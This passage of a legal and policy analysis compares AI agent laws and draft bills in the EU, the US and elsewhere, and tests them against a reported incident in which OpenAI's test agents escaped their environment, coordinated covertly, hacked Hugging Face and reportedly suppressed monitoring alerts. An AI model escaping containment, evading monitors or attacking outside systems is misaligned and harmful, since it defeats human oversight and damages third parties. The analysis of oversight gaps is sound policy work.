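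Responsibility is also divided among several parties. The model's provider knows how it trained the model, the agent's provider knows which tools it added, and the deployer sees what happens in practice, so each depends on the others for information. Supervision is divided too, with the AI Office in Brussels overseeing general-purpose models and national authorities overseeing most other systems. When an agent misbehaves, the authorities may first have to settle which of them has jurisdiction.

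Gardhouse and colleagues also criticize the Act for doing too little to share the benefits of agents fairly, which seems a lot to expect of a product safety law. The lack of guidance is easier to fix. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office had published nothing specifically on agents by early 2026, and its help desk described its thinking as "only preliminary".

### Who pays in Europe

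The AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have kept negligence as the basis of liability but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's breach of duty caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The right to evidence would not have covered an ordinary heating agent, so the shopkeeper could not have used it.

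The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable if a defect causes harm. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. If the technology makes a defect too difficult to prove, a court can presume the product is defective when the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

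The tenant with carbon monoxide poisoning therefore has a good claim against the agent's manufacturer. The shopkeeper has no claim under the directive, because it does not cover property used only for business, such as her stock. She has to rely on national law, which usually means proving negligence.

The directive also has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may exclude this defence, but where it applies, developers will use it when an agent does something nobody expected. It should not always succeed, because researchers know that agents can find harmful shortcuts to a goal. A court could treat that tendency as a discoverable defect even if nobody predicted the closed vents.

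### Warner's bill for consumer agents

S. 5051, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, is the American text most directly about agents. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) calls it the first federal draft law on the subject. Warner released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July, when the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee (US Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026).

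The bill is mainly about competition. An Amazon customer could choose her own agent to shop for her, and Amazon would have to give that agent access on fair terms. If she used Amazon's Alexa instead, Goodman explains, Alexa would have to put her interests ahead of Amazon's.

The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, calls these programs "custodial user agents". It defines one as a "software-based agent" that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform, meaning one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. The definition does not mention AI, so a simple script that reorders cat food would qualify. The draft would usually not cover the heating agent when it switched gas tariffs, because few energy suppliers are that large.

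The draft requires providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission before their agent uses a platform's interface, and this includes people who run an agent only for themselves. The Commission may accept a provider's own statement that it complies, and the Commission or an approved private body must evaluate each registration within 180 days. The draft doesn't settle whether the agent may start work in the meantime. If it has to wait for a favourable evaluation, the requirement is close to licensing rather than simple registration, and could delay even everyday uses such as buying groceries by about six months.

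The agent must follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, avoid foreseeable harm to the user, keep real-time records and act as carefully as a prudent person would. No contract can waive these duties. They fall on the agent itself, which is unusual because software cannot pay a fine. The draft therefore requires the provider to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply.

The text is less clear about when a provider is responsible for its agent's breach. One clause lets the Commission deregister a provider if its agent has violated the duties, apparently even once. Another attributes an agent's violations to the provider only if there is a "pattern or practice" of them. A provider whose agent emptied one customer's bank account would cite the second clause in its defense. A drafter should make a single serious violation enough to hold the provider responsible.

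The rule on delegation has a similar problem. An agent may not pass its authority to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity" without the user's specific consent. If "operated by another entity" applies to the whole list, an assistant could pass its authority to any number of copies of itself without asking, as long as the same company ran them all.

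Suppose an American tenant's agent buys the €900 curtains on a large marketplace even though she set a limit of €150. The agent has breached its duty to follow directions, and she can complain to the Commission. If the same fault affected 2,000 customers, the Commission would count 2,000 violations when setting the fine. But the draft gives her no claim for compensation. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also doesn't settle when an agent binds its user, or how to divide losses among the user, the seller, the platform and the provider.

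The draft gives even less protection to people other than the user, because its duty to avoid harm covers only the user. It leaves the question of harm to businesses and the government to a working group of federal agencies, which would develop proposals on fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill also does not address agents that control a user's web browser and act as the user. This is a large omission because an unregistered agent could use the same website as everyone else. An agent being tested in a laboratory would not have to register either, since the duty to register depends on access to a platform's interface.

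### Other federal bills and the White House accord

Other bills in Congress address dangerous agents more fully. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would set national standards to identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents inside government and company networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would ensure developers can shut down the most powerful systems, and Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

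A Senate draft from September went further, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. A power to block is weaker than a licensing requirement, because a company can lawfully release a model unless officials act in time.

US Senator Dick Durbin's September 2025 bill, *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*, has separate sections on developer and deployer liability. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is newer and closer to Rhode Island's bill. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, it would make developers liable for harm from AI conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it. It would also leave state law in place. If it were enacted, the shopkeeper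 could use her Rhode Island argument in a federal claim.

The executive branch has relied mainly on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit frontier models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. In September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that largely consists of voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The reported terms cover advanced AI generally, not agents specifically. Auditors could in principle examine a system before release, but a voluntary accord cannot require developers to get permission to release it or give victims a legal claim.

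The government's most forceful step that year relied on export controls rather than an AI statute. It imposed the controls in June, forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use, and lifted them at the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Members of both parties questioned the legal basis. The episode is a good argument for a licensing statute, even for people who dislike licensing, because a statute would at least set conditions, deadlines and a right of appeal.

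### Three state laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The heaviest duties apply to those companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The mail-order agent is below the computing threshold, so none of the three laws would cover it.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. It doesn't use the word "agent", but its definition of catastrophic risk fits agents well. The definition covers a model evading its developer's control, as well as a model committing a cyberattack or doing something equivalent to a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. In each case, the event must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion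 of damage. The plan must cover models that the company uses internally, including the risk that one evades oversight, so the law applies to some agents before release. The state can fine a company, but the law doesn't give victims a new right to sue.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the same approach. It adds registration and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

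Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Because the rule covers development, the duty can begin before a model is deployed. A company can satisfy it by filing, so officials learn who is building powerful models but do not decide whether to allow it. From 2028, developers must also publish and follow a safety plan, and an outside auditor must check every year that they do.

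The audits are the most useful part for regulating agents because they examine what the company does. But they test compliance with the company's own plan. If that plan doesn't address agents that recognise when they are being tested, an auditor can still find the company fully compliant.

### Congress after the November elections

In June, Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, which would have required audits twice a year and set penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. DLA Piper (2026) concluded that the bill could displace the state laws on frontier developers.

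That now looks less likely, because Democrats won both houses in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, another bill that she and Obernolte wrote, so that it would override only weaker state laws. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

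The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster and far too few to override a veto. National Law Review expects hearings and demands for documents to come first. House committee leaders have already asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, but there is no penalty for ignoring the request.

### The United Kingdom, Singapore and Australia

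The British government still has no AI bill. No general law requires permission to build or use an agent, and a shopkeeper harmed by one would normally have to prove negligence to recover damages.

The UK Parliament has legislated for one kind of agent, the self-driving car. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself. While the car is driving itself, a company is responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driving seat is not criminally responsible for most driving offences. Under an earlier Act, insurers must compensate people injured by an insured car driving itself, even without proof that anyone was careless. This combination of authorisation, a named company and insurance is stricter than almost anything in the academic drafts. Such rules were easier to write for cars because everyone knows what a car does,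 and driving already required licences and insurance.

Singapore has no statute on agents in finance, but it has detailed guidance. In July 2026 its financial regulator and a group of companies published a white paper, "Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime", which describes a checkpoint that verifies and records each action an agent proposes before it is carried out. If a treasury agent with a limit of S$50,000 tries to pay S$80,000, the checkpoint should stop the payment. Companies have tested the idea in payments, wealth management and compliance work, according to Simmons & Simmons. The checks apply when an agent acts, so they do not cover systems in the laboratory, and the paper is not a law, so it cannot make anyone liable.

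Vietnam's list of high-risk AI, published in June, includes systems that automatically carry out electronic banking transactions. These systems need a conformity assessment before use. The EU's list covers AI used to assess a person's creditworthiness, but not agents that only move money.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced in July that mandatory national standards would replace the country's voluntary approach. A new Office of AI is coordinating the work, and the government expects legislation in 2027. The plans cover data centres and copyright as well as safety. No bill is available yet, so the rules on agents, permits, liability and laboratory testing are undecided.

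Malaysia is a little further ahead, having consulted in July on a proposed AI Governance Bill. The bill would define a deployer as whoever causes an AI system to operate in the real world, including by deciding how and under what conditions people use it. This definition fits the landlord well. It could also fit the company that built the heating agent, if that company runs the agent on its own servers and decides what the agent may control. The bill would allow one company to be both developer and deployer.

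## The drafts and the government texts applied to the Hugging Face incident

The agent that burst the landlord's pipes was a product that one party sold and another switched on. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test at OpenAI, and the AI model behind most of the attack was never meant for sale. Many AI laws apply only once a system reaches customers, so this attack is a good test of their limits.

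### The facts a lawyer would need

OpenAI built the agents, set their tasks and ran them, which made it the developer, deployer and user. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several AI models could hack with reduced safeguards. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype "not intended for release", according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, was also involved.

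Hacking offences usually require a person who meant to break in. The test called for hacking, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to attack a real company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not approved. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

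The dates matter too:

- By 26 May, AI models under test had reached the open internet, and a team inside OpenAI had noticed, as Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report.
- From 11 to 13 July, the agents attacked Hugging Face.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement. It did not know whose agent it was.
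- On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July.
- On 26 August, OpenAI and METR published their reports.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents also got into other outside systems. The reported damage was to computers and confidential code, and nobody seems to have been physically hurt.

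### The same four questions for every text

The table assumes that each text was law in July 2026 and covered both companies. In reality, California's law and the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models were in force, while most of the others were drafts, pending bills or laws not yet in effect. A question mark means the answer depends on interpretation.

| Text and author | Covers the internal test? | Permission needed first? | Who compensates Hugging Face, and on what proof? | Monitoring, reporting or shutdown duty | Fate |
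|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer's act (academic) | Yes | No | OpenAI, strictly if it broke the agency's testing rules (?); otherwise on proof of negligence | Whatever the testing rules required | No legislature took it up |
| Brazilian commission's text (jurists) | Yes (?) | No | OpenAI, unless it proves due care | Report serious incidents; regulator could suspend the system | Senate removed the liability rule; Chamber has yet to vote |
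| Chinese Model Law 1.0 (academic) | Yes | Only if the negative list included such agents (?) | OpenAI, if it broke a duty and cannot disprove fault (?) | Human takeover if listed; Office could order a halt | Revised twice; never official |
| Chinese 2024 draft (academic) | Probably exempt as research (?) | No | Nobody under the draft, if exempt | None, if exempt | Never official |
| *Science* proposal (academic) | Yes, from construction onwards (?) | Banned outright if a dangerously capable long-term planner (?) | No rule | Controls on resources for building such agents | No bill based on it |
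| Rhode Island bill, 2025 (legislators, backed by Weil) | Yes, above its compute and cost thresholds (?) | No | OpenAI, without proof of carelessness, unless it could have anticipated the attack (?) | None | Died in committee |
| Registers, bonds and A-corps (academic) | Hadfield's register of frontier models might (?) | No | A bond pays if OpenAI posted one; otherwise other law decides | Identify the developer; suspend registration | No legislature adopted them |
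| European Law Institute's rules (academic) | No, because no consumer contract | No | No rule | None | Not adopted |
| Ball's draft (policy writer) | Yes, through the published safety framework | No | OpenAI, under ordinary tort law | Publish a plan that covers internal use | Not enacted |
| CAIP's 2024 bill (advocacy) | Yes | Yes, for training and for possessing the weights | OpenAI, strictly, unless "bona fide error" excuses it (?) | Halting plan; emergency suspension | No sponsor |
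| ControlAI's bill (advocacy) | Yes (?) | No permits; some development is a crime (?) | No rule | Precautions; stop order for up to six months | In the Commons without government support |
| Future of Life Institute's two bills (advocacy) | Product bill perhaps (?); loss too small for the catastrophe bill | No | OpenAI, on proof of a defect (?) | Keep test records for six years | Published for states to adopt |
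| Holmes bill (peer) | Yes, once ministers made regulations | No | No rule | AI officer must ensure safe use | Stalled in the Lords |
| EU AI Act (government) | Prototype mostly exempt; GPT-5.6 Sol perhaps not (?) | No | No rule | Incident report for a released model (?) | Model rules in force |
| EU Product Liability Directive (government) | No, because the prototype was never on sale | No | Nobody, since the loss was a business's | None | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
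| UNCITRAL Model Law (government) | No, because no contract | No | No rule | None | Adopted by UNCITRAL in 2024 |
| AI AGENT Act (US senator) | No | No | No rule | None | In committee |
| California's frontier law (government) | Partly, through duties on internal use | No | No rule | Follow the published plan; report if serious enough (?) | In force |
| New York's frontier law (government) | Partly | Registration only | No rule | Report within 72 hours if serious enough (?) | Starts January 2027 |
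| Illinois's frontier law (government) | Yes | Filed statement, no approval | No rule | Safety plan and audits from 2028 | Starts January 2027 |
| Chinese ethics-review measures (government) | Perhaps (?) | Expert review of highly autonomous AI (?) | No rule | Unclear | Trial measures |

### Permission to build and permission to test

The drafts by academics and campaigners are the strictest about requiring permission. The *Science* proposal might have made the prototype illegal to build, and CAIP's draft would have required at least two permits. None of the American or European government texts would have made OpenAI wait for an official's approval. The Illinois text comes closest with its disclosure statement.

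Whether the *Science* ban would have applied depends on what OpenAI trained the prototype to do. Metz and Stone report that its training made it more persistent than many other models, and that it was more collaborative with other agents. That makes it look more like a long-term planning agent, but persistence is not quite the same as a preference for whichever plan works best over a long period. Few people would dispute after the attack that the prototype was dangerous, but an official deciding this beforehand would have had to rely on a description of the training and an estimate of the computing power.

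A permit might not have stopped the test either. Under the Chinese Model Law, officials review the company's own safety assessment. OpenAI designed its test environment to be isolated and would presumably have described it that way. An official who read only the assessment would have had no reason to doubt this unless it mentioned that models had reached the internet in May. CAIP's bill is better on this point because it requires protection against a system escaping during training, but the requirement should also cover evaluations after training.

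Scherer's ten-year-old plan has the most relevant rule, though it requires no permit. He wanted developers to test in a closed environment under the agency's rules, and those who broke the rules would have lost their protection from strict liability. This would give developers a financial reason to check that the environment is closed. The rule might not have covered this incident, however, because one passage of his article applies strict liability only to AI offered for commercial sale or use, and OpenAI never offered the prototype.

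Making such tests much harder would have a drawback, because nearly every draft relies on test results, and turning off a model's safeguards is a sensible way to find out what it could do if somebody else turned them off. Licensing the test environment would be better than requiring approval for every experiment. An inspector could try to get data out of the environment before the developer puts a capable agent into it, and could inspect it again whenever an agent had reached the internet without permission.

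### What Hugging Face would have to prove

OpenAI filled every role, so the usual difficulty of deciding which company is responsible hardly arises. The remaining issue is the standard of proof. On that issue, the academic drafts are much more favorable to the victim than the government texts, which offer Hugging Face no new claim.

Hugging Face would have useful evidence under ordinary negligence law. OpenAI wrote in its report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", although it added that this was with the benefit of hindsight. The internal team made its discovery more than six weeks before the attack. Blycha and colleagues argue that a defendant only has to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen, and that deployers should now expect such harm because of published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions. On that reasoning, OpenAI could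 not defend itself by showing that nobody had predicted an attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face might still lose a negligence case because American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial loss. Copying a company's code does no physical damage, and the company still has the code, so its main losses may be the costs of investigation and repair. A statute meant to deal with hacking by agents should therefore state that unauthorised access and the cost of responding to it count as injury.

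The presumption of fault in the Brazilian commission's text would help Hugging Face more, because OpenAI would have to prove that it took due care. OpenAI would have to explain why it continued testing after May and what it had changed, and it holds the records needed to answer those questions.

The 2025 Rhode Island bill would make the developer strictly liable only if no user could reasonably have anticipated what the AI did. Oddly, because OpenAI was the user as well as the developer, it could avoid strict liability by arguing that its own staff should have seen the attack coming. That argument would practically concede negligence, but Hugging Face would then have to bring a negligence claim and face the problem of financial loss. The bill's drafters were thinking of a customer who misuses somebody else's model. They could have avoided this result by denying the defence to a developer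 that is using its own system.

### Deadlines for reporting and the limits of a stop button

The government texts go further than the drafts on incident reporting for frontier developers. California and New York set reporting deadlines, and their laws address AI that a company uses only internally. The Brazilian and 2024 Chinese drafts also require reports of serious incidents, but the Chinese draft would probably have exempted this test as research. Scherer's act, the *Science* proposal and the Rhode Island bill are not about incident reporting.

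How useful those deadlines are depends on when the clock starts. If it started on 19 July, OpenAI would have had until 22 July to report in New York and until 3 August in California. OpenAI had announced the attack publicly by then, so a report would mostly have repeated the news. If the clock started on 26 May, the deadlines would have been 29 May and 10 June, a month or more before anyone attacked Hugging Face. A report in June could have prevented the attack.

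But neither state's law seems likely to have required the earlier report, because both concentrate on incidents connected with catastrophic risk, and in May the models had not caused harm close to that level. A drafter could require developers to report any escape from a test environment, even if it did no damage. OpenAI voluntarily went some way towards this on 16 September, when it published a disclosure framework under which it would favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. A statute would hold OpenAI to that standard even after it became inconvenient, and would apply it to competitors too.

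Reports to officials would not necessarily have told Hugging Face who had attacked it. The company knew on 16 July that the attacker was an AI agent, but OpenAI did not identify itself until 20 July. Hadfield, Kolt and Werbach want registers to solve this problem. Their registers would help when an agent identifies itself to make a purchase, but an agent breaking into a computer is unlikely to identify itself. Requiring developers to notify victims as soon as they discover an attack would have helped Hugging Face more, and would not depend on the agent's cooperation.

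Shutdown powers would have done even less, because nobody with the power to stop the attack knew that it was happening. OpenAI detected suspicious activity six days after the attack had ended. The Chinese Model Law's right to take over a listed system and ControlAI's stop orders would have the same problem. These powers might prevent the next attack, but they could not have interrupted this one.

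Monitoring therefore matters more than a stop button, but agents may be able to disable it. California alleges that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If a law only requires a company to monitor its agents, the company could comply by using a monitor that the agents control. The law should also require the company to run the monitor on a separate system that the agents cannot reach and to have someone test it regularly.

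### A laboratory that can reach the internet

The worst gap, shared by the EU AI Act and the 2024 Chinese draft, is that both largely exempt research before release. This attack came out of that kind of research. The exemption should end when an experiment could affect outsiders, rather than when the company starts selling something.

The attack on Hugging Face also falls into a gap between rules on catastrophic risk and ordinary liability law. The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm and California's definition of catastrophic risk both set thresholds far above the loss it caused, while ordinary liability law works best for physical injury and damaged property. Most attacks in which agents copy data would fall into the same gap, and these may well be the most common early warnings of something worse.

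Neither governments nor academics have settled the legal position of companies less obviously responsible than OpenAI. In a share-offering document quoted by Blycha and colleagues, Anthropic warns investors that it may face claims over its agents' actions even where the customer configured or supervised the agent. The company also warns that it is unclear when an agent's actions create binding obligations for the user. If a customer had been running the Hugging Face test on OpenAI's models, the two companies would probably have argued at length in any lawsuit over which of them was responsible.

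### Existing law and the California case

Without waiting for new statutes, state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI in a letter dated 4 August that its inability or unwillingness to make its products safe posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm" to their states. The coalition had 15 members, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the industry, though Myrow (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that such investigations can take years.

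California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Department of Justice took the position that developers must ensure their models do not carry out cyberattacks "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service". If the courts agree, existing California law covers the internal tests that several AI statutes exempt.

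Bonta sued on 16 November 2026. The complaint, *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, filed in the Superior Court in San Francisco, makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One is for public nuisance. The other is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Blycha and colleagues, citing the complaint, list the alleged practices as creating a public nuisance, misleading the public about safety, allowing agents to get into other people's systems, and testing highly capable models without adequate security and monitoring.

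Neither claim is brought under California's frontier AI law. That is understandable, since the law mainly addresses catastrophic risks and nobody died in the Hugging Face incident. The first state lawsuit over attacks by AI agents therefore relies on general rules about honest business and harm to the community that long predate such agents.

The nuisance claim may be the harder one. A public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the best-documented attack hit one company. California therefore points to many other incidents and to the danger to hospitals, power grids and banks. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, but IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases OpenAI reported, not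 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI told Myrow that it had found no other incident as severe. The state disagrees and cites an agent that got into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

To prove its claim about misleading statements, California has to show that OpenAI described its testing as safer than it was. The claim does not depend on how many people an attack affected. OpenAI's reports will be part of the evidence, and the transparency rules that Ball and the state legislatures favour would produce more evidence of this kind.

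Foreseeability is central to the case. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. That reply may help more with public opinion than in court, because it makes it harder to claim that the attack was a surprise.

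The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. In the complaint, Bonta dismisses OpenAI's response to the subpoenas as a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times, published a detailed report and commissioned an independent one.

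Hugging Face is unlikely to get much money from California's case against OpenAI. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the state as seeking damages, but the complaint's title, as Blycha and colleagues cite it, lists abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and return any money or property it acquired unfairly.

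The civil penalties are $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack separately, that attack would add about $3.5 million. Both sums are small for OpenAI. The penalties would become serious only if the court counted a violation for every person who had relied on a misleading statement, or if it ordered the defendants to give up a large amount of profit.

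The injunction matters more. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to improve its monitoring and adopt other safeguards. The court would then be setting safety rules for one developer after an attack, when no legislature had set them for all developers beforehand. A judge can look closely at what went wrong at one company, but has no inspectors and no authority over competitors outside the case.

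A few days before California sued, Public Citizen and other non-profits brought a separate case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. They want a pause in AI development, arguing that the companies cannot adequately control what they build. This pause would be broader than the ban in *Science*, which would not have covered ordinary chatbots.

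No court had ruled on California's allegations when IBTimes UK reported on the complaint. Ho thinks the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened, though Myrow notes that the public may never see it if the parties settle.
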